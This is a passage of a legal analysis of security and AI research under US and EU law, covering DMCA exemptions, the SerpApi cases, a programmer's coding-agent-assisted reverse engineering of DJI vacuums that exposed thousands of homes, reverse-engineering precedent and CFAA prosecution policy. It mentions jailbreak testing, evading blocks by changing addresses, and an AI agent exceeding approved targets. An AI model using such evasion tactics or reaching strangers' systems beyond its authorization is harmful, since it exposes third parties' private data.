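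The NTIA had proposed dropping that requirement for AI research. The Register had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no legal right to use. Because running a large model costs money, she thought that abuse might make companies less able to offer free or cheap services. Her concern is reasonable for hosted systems but doesn't apply to the encrypted phone app, which runs on the researcher's own device and electricity. The petitioners gave her no evidence about such cases. Their examples of research on models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, showed no interference with that research.

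### Google v. SerpApi

Two lawsuits from 2025 have since tested what counts as an access control on a website that almost anyone can visit. Both concern SerpApi, the reseller of Google's search results. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small test to the browser of an unfamiliar visitor. A person's browser passes without the person noticing, but most automated systems fail. Google sued that December, alleging that SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones and shared one browser's clearance with other browsers that had not taken the test. In its complaint, Google (2025) cited the fixed damages for each act of circumvention. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), at SerpApi's volume these would far exceed the company's yearly revenue of a few million dollars.

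Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026 for two reasons. First, many search results contain nothing copyrighted, and a measure that guards no copyrighted work cannot be an access control under the Act. She dismissed that part of the case permanently. Second, other results come with a panel of facts that may include an image Google has a licence to display, but Google had not alleged facts showing that the images' owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect them. She let Google try again on that part. It filed a new complaint on 10 August, which PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* described as reducing the dispute to whether the copyright owners had agreed. In its motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had neither disclosed nor quoted the agreements. According to Novaknown's report on the case, the judge dismissed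 the new complaint too in November.

SerpApi (2026) celebrated the July ruling as a defeat for attempts to control public pages through the DMCA. The ruling is more mixed for AI researchers, because the judge accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. That is in tension with the Register's view that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person using them is unauthorized, because a browser that presents another browser's clearance closely resembles a researcher who logs in with a colleague's account.

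A researcher could not easily use the arguments that defeated Google either, because an AI company owns the copyright in at least some of the code behind its service and can authorize its own protections. Her better argument is that she reaches only the model's answers, many of which may not be protected by copyright. The Register likewise doubted that users of a hosted system ever gain access to the model itself.

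A federal court in New York then took a broader view of the same technology. Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity for getting past SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. As Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) recounts, the defendants argued that a measure cannot control access to something any human visitor may read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. It also found that Reddit, unlike Google, had described its agreements in enough detail to suggest that Reddit had authorized the protection. The court let most of the DMCA claims proceed, though at this stage it had to decide only whether they were plausible.

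That reasoning most weakens the Register's conclusion about changing network addresses, for which she cited *Couponcabin*. In that case, the block failed as an access control because other routes remained open. In the Reddit case, SearchGuard could qualify as one even though it let every human visitor through. A researcher who keeps changing her address to escape a limit or a ban now resembles SerpApi, which according to Reddit used intermediary servers and false browser details. Pausing between requests is no riskier than before. Opening a new account remains defensible as long as most district courts hold their current view.

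The Register's position on jailbreak prompts is the most convincing. SearchGuard controls who gets access, whereas a model's safeguards affect only the answers given to a user who already has it. A researcher who automates her work should still be careful about how her program connects, because thousands of disguised requests could each count as a separate act with its own damages.

### The 2027 round

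The next round has begun, on the timetable in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Petitions closed on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the Office announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption has to go through the full procedure again because opponents offered serious evidence against it. Supporters of new exemptions must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

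The security-research exemption is on course for renewal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists it, and *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the Office intends to renew it. The quick renewal procedure does not allow changes of wording, so the exemption will still be limited to security flaws and require a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

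The Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions and grouped them, together with the medical-device dispute, into ten classes. Gayed names six of the ten, covering captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair, and none of these concerns research on AI systems. AI comes up in the renewal of an exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit universities analyse large collections of texts and films. The Office confirmed, in answer to a publishers' association, that those researchers may break digital locks to compile training data for AI models, within the exemption's limits.

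The Register had invited AI researchers to return in this round with proof that Section 1201 was hindering them. Unless one of the other four classes covers research on bias in AI, an exemption for that research could not begin before October 2030.

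## Reverse engineering a product with an AI model

Section 1201 governs bypassing the access controls on software. Ordinary copyright, contract and trade-secret law determine what a person may do with the software once she can read it, and computer-crime law applies if she also accesses the maker's servers. An incident with a robot vacuum cleaner in early 2026 raised nearly all of these issues.

### The owner who reached 7,000 vacuums

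Sammy Azdoufal, a French programmer living in Barcelona, bought a Romo vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI and wanted to drive it with a PlayStation controller. He told Forster (2026), in *French programmer says he accidentally hacked 7000 robot vacuums*, that he tried to work out what DJI's app sent to the robot when he moved it. He gave much of the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026), the agent analysed the app, while PC Gamer reported that it analysed the traffic between the vacuum and DJI's servers. The difference matters legally because taking the app apart, unlike watching traffic, means copying DJI's code.

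Azdoufal extracted the token, a kind of digital key, that identified him to DJI's servers as a customer, and used it to connect his own program. The servers checked that the token was valid but not which machines belonged to him, so he received data from about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including floor plans and rough locations. He said he could also use the cameras and microphones, which he tried out with a friend. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of a report by The Verge, describes a live demonstration in which his program listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes. He also produced an accurate floor plan of a Verge journalist's home from the serial number of a vacuum the journalist was reviewing. By then DJI had cut off his access to other people's cameras, microphones and controls.

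Azdoufal had emailed DJI, received no immediate reply and gone to The Verge, and he posted about his discoveries as he made them. He admitted that he had not followed the usual rules for reporting flaws, but said that following them would probably have left the flaw open for longer. DJI first told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the week before, but half an hour after that statement arrived, the reporter watched thousands of vacuums still sending data. DJI then said that it had found the flaw itself in late January and issued patches on 8 and 10 February, the first of which had not reached all its servers. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DJI's later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, says that two outside researchers also reported the flaw and that the company had no evidence of misuse. Azdoufal's speaker profile, Sessionize's *Sammy Azdoufal*, says DJI paid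 him a $30,000 reward.

### Copying code in order to understand it

If the agent did decompile the app, turning its machine code into something readable, it necessarily made copies, and the right to make copies belongs to the copyright owner. Courts treat disassembling the same way.

The leading American ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc.* (1992). Accolade, a game publisher, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console but would not accept a licence that made Sega the games' exclusive manufacturer. It bought a console and three game cartridges, disassembled the games, and wrote a manual describing what a game needed to run. Its programmers worked from the manual, and each of their games contained 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code out of at least 500,000 bytes.

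The judges held that copies made while developing a product can infringe copyright even if the finished product contains nothing from the original. But they found that Accolade's copying was fair use. Copyright protects the way a programmer has written a program, not what the program does, and people generally can't work out what machine code does without copying it. If disassembly were always unfair, a copyright owner would gain a monopoly over functions that only a patent can protect. Disassembly is therefore fair use if it is the only way to reach the unprotected parts of a program and the person has a legitimate reason to look at them. According to the treatise Digital Law Online, the Federal Circuit had taken much the same view a little over a month earlier in a dispute between Atari and Nintendo.

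Eight years later Sony tried to turn the "only way" condition into a limit on the number of copies. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation* (2000), Connectix had written software for playing PlayStation games on a Macintosh. Its engineers copied the PlayStation's firmware onto their computers, watched it run, and disassembled parts of it when watching was not enough. Sony argued that disassembling the whole program once would have required fewer copies. The court replied that the method had to be necessary but each use of it did not, and that it had no wish to supervise engineering choices. It also rejected the trial court's distinction between studying Sony's code, which the trial court thought lawful, and using the code to develop a product. *Does Intermediate Copying of Computer Software for the Purpose of Reverse Engineering* (Donahoe, 2001) describes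 the decision as a further expansion of developers' freedom to copy.

Azdoufal wanted to make a game controller work with his vacuum, an aim much like Accolade's, and the commands that steer a robot are functional. But he would have trouble showing that decompiling the app was necessary if he could have learned the commands by watching traffic. *Connectix* does not fully resolve this problem, because both methods the judges compared there involved copying the program. Someone looking for a security flaw can often show necessity more easily, since many flaws cannot be seen without examining the code. Neither case concerned security research, though looking for flaws in a product one owns should easily count as a legitimate reason.

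### When the licence forbids it

Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim but not to a claim for breach of contract. Harold Bowers, the plaintiff in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies, Inc* (2003), sold add-on software for engineering drawing programs under a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. It was a shrink-wrap licence, which comes in the package and takes effect when the customer opens it. His competitor Baystate obtained copies of the software and, about three months later, released a revised product with many of the same features. The jury awarded Bowers $3.8 million for breach of contract and just over half that for copyright infringement. The trial judge struck out the copyright award as a duplicate, and the Federal Circuit upheld the contract verdict.

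The court concluded that copyright law does not override such a clause. Judge Dyk disagreed, citing a 1988 decision in which the Fifth Circuit refused to apply a Louisiana law that let software licences forbid decompilation. Most scholars have sided with him. Gomulkiewicz defends the majority in *Fostering the Business of Innovation* and notes that courts have followed it despite the criticism. A researcher in the United States should therefore assume that a ban on reverse engineering in her licence is enforceable.

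Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for loss, and Bowers was competing for customers with a company that had used his product to improve its own. An owner who studies one vacuum and sells nothing causes the maker little loss of that kind, though defending a lawsuit may cost her more than any damages.

Trade-secret law is more permissive. A manufacturer's unpublished protocol may be a trade secret, but the law forbids only improper ways of learning it. *Enforcing Reverse Engineering Prohibitions in Shrink- and Click-wrap Licenses* (Coats, Cooper and Shean, 2003) cites the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Kewanee v. Bicron* as evidence that reverse engineering has long been accepted as legitimate. The federal trade-secret statute of 2016 explicitly says that reverse engineering is not an improper means. The EU's trade-secret directive, also from 2016, allows people to take apart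 a product they lawfully possess, unless they are under a valid legal duty not to. An enforceable licence clause against reverse engineering could therefore also remove a researcher's protection under trade-secret law in Europe.

### The rules in the European Union

Azdoufal lives in Spain, so European law would govern most of his copying. The EU's Software Directive gives the copyright owner control over reproducing and altering a program, but a lawful user may observe, study and test the program without permission while running it as they are entitled to. They may also decompile it without permission if that is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it. A licence cannot take either right away.

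The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2021 that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, as IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022) explains. Top System, a Belgian software company, had sued the Belgian state because a public body decompiled its software to switch off a faulty function. The company argued that the law allowed decompiling only to make programs work together. According to the law firm Wiggin, a contract may regulate how the purchaser corrects errors but may not prohibit corrections, and the purchaser may not use the decompiled code for any other purpose or reproduce it. The case arose under the original 1991 directive, but SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) notes that the relevant parts of the 2009 version are the same in substance.

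No court has settled whether a security hole counts as an "error" under the directive's exception for correcting errors, since an app with one may work perfectly for its user. The flaw Azdoufal found was on DJI's servers, where no customer could correct it. Decompiling the app to connect a game controller has a stronger legal basis, but the directive forbids using the information obtained for any other purpose. Someone who decompiles it for that reason, notices a flaw and publishes what the code contains has arguably gone beyond what the directive allows. American fair use is more flexible about the purpose of decompiling, but European law gives more protection against restrictions in the licence.

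### Reading his own device's traffic

Watching the messages between a phone and vacuum one owns and a server is the safest of the three acts. It copies little or none of the maker's program, and the directive's right to observe a running program covers much of it. Like the camera researcher's tests on her own network, it generally falls outside the CFAA.

DJI says it always encrypted the vacuum's traffic. But as with Google's search results, Section 1201 applies only where the protection guards a copyrighted work, and a message that a vacuum is in the living room with 80% battery is hardly a copyrighted work. A video stream or a software update is a harder case. DJI had issued Azdoufal the token for his own vacuum, so taking it from his own device harmed nobody. Using it in a program that DJI had not approved may well have breached the app's terms.

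### Other people's vacuums

Azdoufal had reached vacuums that belonged to strangers, through servers that were DJI's responsibility. He said in his defence that he had not broken in: "I didn't bypass, I didn't crack, brute force, whatever." The trade site DroneXL (2026) agreed that he "didn't hack anything", since he had used his own token. The argument has some force in Europe, where a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize intentional access without right when the offender infringes a security measure. DJI's servers had no such measure separating one customer's vacuum from another's. DJI also said that it stored European owners' data on cloud servers in the United States, so the CFAA could apply as well. The case would then depend on whether he had "authorization", which courts have interpreted in conflicting ways.

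At first he meant to reach one vacuum and was surprised to find thousands, so his initial access to other people's machines was accidental. Once he understood what was happening, every further connection was deliberate. He limited the intrusion. He tested the camera with a friend, and the journalist whose floor plan he produced had supplied the serial number. He also gave a restricted version of his program to another Romo owner, who used it to watch his own vacuum. But his scanner was also collecting data from thousands of households that had not consented, and those who did consent could not authorize him to use DJI's servers.

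The demonstration for The Verge was probably his riskiest act legally, but it was useful. The reporter had wondered whether the AI had invented the vacuums, and the demonstration settled that. It also proved that DJI had announced a fix too early. He could have shown both more cautiously by using two vacuums whose owners had agreed, without listing the rest.

The agent's involvement does little to change his legal position, because he set the goal and kept using the program after he knew what it could access. If he had left the agent running overnight and found in the morning that it had catalogued strangers' homes, a prosecutor would have had much more trouble showing that he intended it.

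DJI had responded very differently to an earlier researcher. According to DroneXL, Kevin Finisterre found in 2017 that DJI's developers had left private keys in public code, and he used the keys to access customers' flight logs and identity documents. After he reported the problem, DJI promised him $30,000, offered a contract that lawyers told him not to sign, and then threatened him under the CFAA. No court ruled on either man's conduct, so what happened to each of them depended largely on how the company reacted.

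### Sending the code to a hosted model

Like the camera researcher's upload of her firmware, sending decompiled code to a hosted model creates another copy, this time on the provider's computers. *Connectix* suggests that this copy is harmless if it serves the same study, because the judges refused to decide fair use by the number of copies. If the provider keeps a copy to train future models, that serves a different purpose, and a court would have to decide separately whether it is fair use. European law is stricter. The Software Directive restricts passing on information obtained by decompiling for interoperability, and the *Top System* ruling forbids reproducing decompiled code. A researcher could reasonably argue that a hosted model is a tool she rents, like a cloud drive, but courts have yet to rule on this. She can reduce the risk by choosing a provider that promises not to train on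 her data, or remove it by running a downloadable model on her own computer.

Models may also affect the reasoning in *Sega*, which depended partly on the fact that people cannot read machine code. A model can often explain machine code without first producing a readable version of the whole program. It still has to copy the code to load it, so the main argument for fair use still applies. But if a model can work out a device's commands from traffic alone, the manufacturer has a new argument that decompiling was unnecessary.

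### When the model has seen the original

A programmer who has never seen a rival's code cannot copy it, but an AI model may have been trained on that code, and its user usually has no way of knowing. The training data is likely to include open-source software and may include any program whose code has leaked. If the model reproduces part of the original code in a supposedly independent replacement, the result may infringe copyright even if the user was unaware of the copying, because civil liability for copyright infringement does not require knowledge.

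The nearest precedent is the dispute between Atari and Nintendo. Atari wanted to understand the program that kept unlicensed games off Nintendo's console, and it illicitly obtained a copy of the source code from the Copyright Office. According to *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*, the court ruled that copying the program to understand it would have been fair use, but that Atari's copying was not because it used the illicitly obtained source code.

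By analogy, using a model trained partly on stolen source code could make an otherwise lawful project unlawful. The analogy is imperfect, since Atari knew where its copy came from and a model's user normally does not know what the model was trained on. It is weaker still for published open-source code, which anyone may read, although a rewrite that reproduces the code would have to comply with its licence.

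### Clean rooms with two models

Companies that build compatible products often use a "clean room". One group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which never sees the original, writes new code from the description. If the two programs resemble each other, the company can argue that the similarity was necessary for the program to do its job. The law does not require this procedure. The trial judge in Accolade's case thought a clean room would have made disassembly unnecessary. The Ninth Circuit called that a clear error, because someone had to disassemble the games to learn what the description should contain.

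One AI model can read the decompiled code and another can write the replacement. This has an advantage over using human programmers, because the operator can keep a complete record of everything the second model received. With human programmers, a company has to rely largely on their word that they never looked at the decompiled code.

The weakness is that the second model may have been trained on the original, in which case it has effectively seen it. Two sessions of the same model share no messages, but they share all of their training, and the project's records will not show whether that training included the original. Using a different company's model helps only if its training data did not include the original. The reading model's description may also carry over the original's names, structure or comments along with its functions, and copyright can protect all of these except the functions.

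No court has decided whether a clean room that uses two AI models works. A careful developer would use a model that was probably not trained on the original code, have a person check the description, and compare the finished code with the original.

Many projects will have no such separation. In a September blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Rick Brewster, who wrote the image editor Paint.NET, praising an AI agent's "tireless reverse engineering work". The agent had worked out the formulas needed to reimplement the effects in Direct2D, a Microsoft graphics library. Formulas are free for anyone to use. Whether a replacement is lawful depends on whether its code came from the formulas alone, which is harder to prove if the same agent worked out the formulas and wrote the code.

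### Reverse engineering when it is cheap

Willison also argues that hobbyists could always reverse engineer their home devices but rarely found it worth the effort until coding agents arrived. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, sees the vacuum incident as a sign that people with less technical knowledge can now find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal is a poor example of this, since he is a programmer who used to work in cybersecurity, but the claim is still plausible. Many of the newcomers will not know the law or the customs for reporting flaws.

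Fair use does not require the copier to work hard, and the judges in *Connectix* objected to rules that would force engineers to waste effort. They also accepted that Connectix's product would compete with Sony's console, because copyright does not protect an owner from competition by independently written software. Connectix took about six months to produce its first version. A manufacturer whose product an AI agent can imitate in a few days may find such competition much harder to withstand, but under *Sega* and *Connectix* its copyright claim is no stronger than Sony's was.

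Trade-secret protection depends on how hard the information is to discover. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most US states have adopted, information is a trade secret only if others cannot readily ascertain it by proper means, and reverse engineering is a proper means. A protocol that once took an expert months to work out may lose its protection when someone who owns the product can do the same in an evening with a coding agent.

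Manufacturers that can no longer use trade-secret law will probably rely more on their licences. In the United States, *Bowers* supports enforcing those licences. In the EU, a licence cannot stop a customer from decompiling the app if she has no other way to make her own controller work with the vacuum.

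## The US promise not to prosecute good-faith security researchers

If US law applied to Sammy Azdoufal's use of DJI's servers, the case would depend on whether he had "authorization" under the CFAA. Federal prosecutors once read the Act broadly and charged people who had not broken through any technical barrier. The Supreme Court narrowed part of the Act in 2021, and in May 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers.

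### Offences and civil claims under the CFAA

The Act's broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. Reading the information counts as obtaining it. The offence applies to any "protected computer", which includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce and so, in practice, almost anything connected to the internet. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year in prison, but it rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the access furthered another crime or a civil wrong.

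A person also faces up to five years in prison if she gains unauthorized access to defraud someone and obtains something of value, or if she demands money while threatening to reveal information she obtained without authorization. A researcher who reports a flaw, attaches a sample of customers' data and asks for a fee should therefore avoid making her silence depend on payment.

A victim normally has two years to sue. The suit must involve a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to certain government computers. A company suing a researcher would usually rely on the $5,000 loss and could then recover only economic damages.

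The $5,000 loss threshold is easy to meet in courts that count the cost of investigating, because a few days of consultants' fees can exceed it even if the consultants find nothing wrong. The Supreme Court suggested in 2021 that loss should mean technological harm, such as corrupted files. Courts that already interpreted "loss" narrowly have followed the suggestion, while others still interpret it broadly.

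### Auernheimer and Swartz

In 2010 AT&T's website gave out the email addresses of iPad owners to anyone who sent it a valid device number, without asking for a password. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that collected about 114,000 addresses, and his associate Andrew Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. Spitler pleaded guilty. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. Prosecutors had charged the access as a felony rather than a misdemeanour by arguing that it also furthered a violation of New Jersey's own hacking law.

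The Third Circuit threw out Auernheimer's conviction in 2014 because the trial had taken place in New Jersey, where neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been. The judges therefore did not decide whether the access was unauthorized, but they remarked that the trial had produced no evidence of anyone breaching a password or other code-based barrier. By then Auernheimer had spent about a year in prison.

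Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for open access to research, downloaded millions of academic articles from the digital library JSTOR in 2010 and 2011. He used the campus network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was open to visitors. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his computer, he changed its network address and later connected a laptop in a wiring closet. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 13 felony counts of wire fraud and CFAA offences. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial, and the prosecutors dropped the case. Members of Congress then proposed "Aaron's Law", which would have stopped prosecutors from treating a breach of terms of service as a hacking offence, but Congress did not pass it.

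Neither Auernheimer nor Swartz was a typical security researcher. Auernheimer went to a journalist, and prosecutors produced chat logs in which he and Spitler talked about profiting from the data. Swartz was not looking for security flaws. Their cases still worried researchers, because they often collect data that a website gives out without a password or use a network in ways its owner dislikes.

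### The gates test in *Van Buren*

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who was caught in an FBI sting looking up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court had to decide whether someone who uses valid access for a forbidden purpose "exceeds authorized access".

The Act defines "exceeds authorized access" as using authorized access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances, and that Van Buren was therefore not entitled to the record for a private purpose. Justice Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, concluded that "so" referred only to the method of using a computer that the person may access. On her reading, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information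 from areas of the computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed to access the licence-plate records, so his motive did not matter.

Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter particular areas within it. She also argued that the government's interpretation would make employees criminals for reading the news on a work computer. Justice Thomas, in dissent, replied that permission normally depends on circumstances. For example, a valet may park a car but may not take it for a joyride.

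Under the ruling, the camera researcher does not exceed her authorized access merely by using her own account on the maker's server for a purpose the maker dislikes. Another customer's recordings are off limits to her. But a footnote left open whether only code can restrict access or whether a contract can too. If only code counts, Azdoufal could argue that DJI had not restricted his access, because its servers checked that his token was valid and then sent him everyone's data. A prosecutor would answer that each customer's account was a separate area, even though DJI had failed to enforce the boundary.

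### What the 2022 policy asks of prosecutors

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of its manual for prosecutors, resolves most of that question in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas. Restrictions in contracts, terms of service and employers' policies do not count, except for the rare one that completely bars a person from particular files or accounts. The policy rules out charges over a false dating profile or over the fictional accounts that researchers create on hiring or housing sites to test for discrimination.

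The policy helps Azdoufal less than this suggests. Under it, for example, prosecutors may charge a user who is allowed to access only his own account on a shared service but accesses someone else's.

Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. They can use messages that clearly told the defendant to stay out, the defendant's own words or behaviour, or technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. Azdoufal's accidental first connection to strangers' vacuums would therefore be much harder to charge than his later ones. The requirement also matters for researchers who use AI agents, since they may not know which computers an agent has contacted.

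The instruction to decline cases over good-faith security research is the last of eight factors that prosecutors should weigh when the evidence is strong enough to convict. The charging policy takes its definition from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation on the Section 1201 exemption, so a person must act solely to find or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily for security. The policy sensibly leaves out the exemption's requirement of a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, because a researcher with permission would normally have committed no offence under the CFAA. It can therefore protect someone who tests a stranger's server without asking, but it excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owners.

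The promise requires that access be solely for good-faith security research. Azdoufal's early access was not research, because he was trying to drive his vacuum with a game controller, although a sympathetic prosecutor could treat what he did after discovering the flaw as research. He would have more trouble meeting the requirement to avoid harm, because his scanner kept collecting data from thousands of homes. The chat logs would have undermined any claim that Auernheimer meant to use the data primarily for security. Swartz could not have claimed to be looking for a flaw. The limits on contract-based charges might have helped him more, but MIT's and JSTOR's attempts to block him would have been evidence that he knew he was unwelcome.

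Before bringing any CFAA charge, a prosecutor must consult the Justice Department's computer-crime section. If the section advises against charging someone with exceeding authorized access, the prosecutor needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to go ahead. For other CFAA charges, including access without authorization, the prosecutor may only have to inform that office. A researcher who enters a server on which she has no account therefore has less procedural protection than one who goes beyond her own account.

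The policy remained in place after the change of administration in 2025. In May 2026, the manual's text still bore its May 2022 date, and the passages on good faith and awareness were unchanged. The Department of Justice has moved the press release announcing the policy to its web archive, but this does not affect the manual. President Trump's June 2026 order to prioritize AI-assisted hacking cases may affect how prosecutors use their discretion, especially since the policy directs them to consider whether a novel technique increases the need for deterrence.

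### What the policy leaves uncovered

The policy does not stop companies from suing, so Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* concluded that researchers cannot rely on it for concrete assurances against liability. A company might lose such a case under *Van Buren*, which binds every court, but the researcher would still have to pay for a defence.

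State hacking laws also still apply, and Auernheimer's case shows that they can make a federal charge more serious. Under the policy, federal prosecutors can consider whether another jurisdiction is likely to prosecute effectively if they decline, but the policy does not suggest that they refer good-faith cases elsewhere.

The CFAA policy does not govern charges under other federal statutes, such as those against fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud. It describes a popular belief that *Van Buren*, the charging policy and the copyright exemption have left software researchers with only civil risks. A study that uses invented identities involves deception, and Swartz's indictment included wire fraud alongside the hacking counts.

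The definition of good-faith research does not clearly cover tests of whether an AI model is biased or produces dangerous content. It refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability", the same words that the Register declined to broaden for AI researchers in 2024. HackerOne has since introduced a standard promise that companies can make to people who test AI systems, saying that such testing does not fit neatly into the usual rules for reporting flaws.

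An AI researcher may still benefit from the rest of the policy. If she opens an ordinary account with a public chatbot and uses prompts that the terms forbid, she has only broken a contract, and the Department will not bring a case for exceeding authorized access on that basis alone. But the policy treats her as unauthorized once she has received and understood an unambiguous written notice to stop. A clear suspension email would probably count, so a banned researcher who returns under a new name, like the one who opened new Midjourney accounts, could no longer rely on the policy's terms-of-service provision. If she was testing for bias, the research provision might not protect her either.

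### How legal risk affects researchers

Park and Thomas's interviews in the United States and Britain are the best evidence of whether the policy has reassured anyone. The 54 hours of interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers. They began more than two years after the Department issued its policy, but the researchers described projects and incidents going back more than three decades.

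Pisaniello and colleagues' article on the study lists contracts first among the legal risks that participants named most often, followed by the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. The CFAA's high place suggests that the charging policy has not removed participants' fear of the CFAA, though some may have been recalling threats from before 2022. The list also supports the view that prosecutors are only part of the problem, since the Department of Justice's promise does not cover contracts or defamation.

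The consequences went beyond abandoned projects. One participant spent many months in prison, and the post mentions more than one conviction later overturned. Another lost weight while waiting for a lawsuit over graduate research. One participant reported a visit from armed police after emailing people to warn them of a security incident.

According to the post, three of the researchers who were afraid to report flaws received offers of "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence, in some cases from people they could not identify. An unreported flaw stays open, so an intelligence service or criminal group that buys it may be able to use it for years. The post's claim that this hoarding of flaws is happening "at scale" goes further than the evidence, because Pisaniello and colleagues warn that their data do not allow quantitative comparisons. Disclose.io also has an interest in the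 result, because the study recommends its services by name.

Lawyers made a noticeable difference. One lawyer said that companies often dropped a threat as soon as a lawyer stepped in for the researcher. People who hired their own lawyer were overwhelmingly positive about it, but experiences with university lawyers, who represent the university, were more often bad than good. Researchers who had worked in both settings generally felt better protected in industry. Students and independent researchers therefore face the most risk, because they have the least money for a lawyer.

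The study recommends that companies pledge not to threaten good-faith researchers and that law-enforcement agencies adopt written policies against pursuing them. The disclose.io post recommends the American charging policy as the model to build on. A written policy gives a researcher's lawyer something to cite in a first conversation with a prosecutor, even if a judge would not enforce it.

### Firms that may break in with official approval

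On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), a memorandum that creates a way for private companies to get official approval for hacking. Vetted American firms may take part in operations against foreign groups that commit computer crime against the United States or its people. These operations can include secret surveillance and disrupting or destroying systems. The memorandum describes surveillance as access "without authorization from the owner or operator", which the CFAA forbids.

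Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme. They must review each proposed operation and approve it in writing before anyone acts. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A firm that finds it has gone beyond its approval, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.

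The firms must sign a contract with one of the two departments. The memorandum instructs the directors to let the departments require a bond of at least $1 million, which a firm would forfeit if it broke the contract. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, describes the bond as compulsory for every firm, but the memorandum leaves that decision to the departments.

A president cannot suspend a criminal statute by memorandum, and this memorandum requires the programme to comply with the CFAA. The programme's legal cover comes from an exception in the Act for lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity "of a law enforcement agency" or an intelligence agency. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that no court has squarely decided whether the exception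 protects private companies working for such an agency.

That question may matter less than it seems, because it is unclear who would carry out the operations. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". If government staff break in while firms supply tools and propose targets, the exception easily applies. But other passages, including the definition of participating companies, suggest that the firms themselves would act.

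Criminals often work through other people's computers, so an operation against them could damage an innocent company's systems. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) finds protection from federal prosecution but no apparent shield against civil claims, and lists CFAA, tort and intellectual-property suits. This may be too pessimistic about the CFAA. Under the exception, the Act "does not prohibit" the activity, and private parties can sue under the Act only over a violation. If the exception applies, it should therefore defeat civil CFAA claims as well as criminal charges. If it does not apply, because a court excludes contractors or because the contractor exceeded its approval, the contractor is exposed to both.

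Either way, a firm could still face claims under other laws. The memorandum does not cover state hacking laws, foreign laws, insurance or whether the government would reimburse a firm that lost a lawsuit. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from state tort claims, but Cooper and Chertoff note that a recent Supreme Court decision limits this to conduct that the government specifically ordered or authorized. A firm whose AI agent went beyond the approved target would have a weak claim to that immunity. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of the largest companies will accept legal risks this poorly defined.

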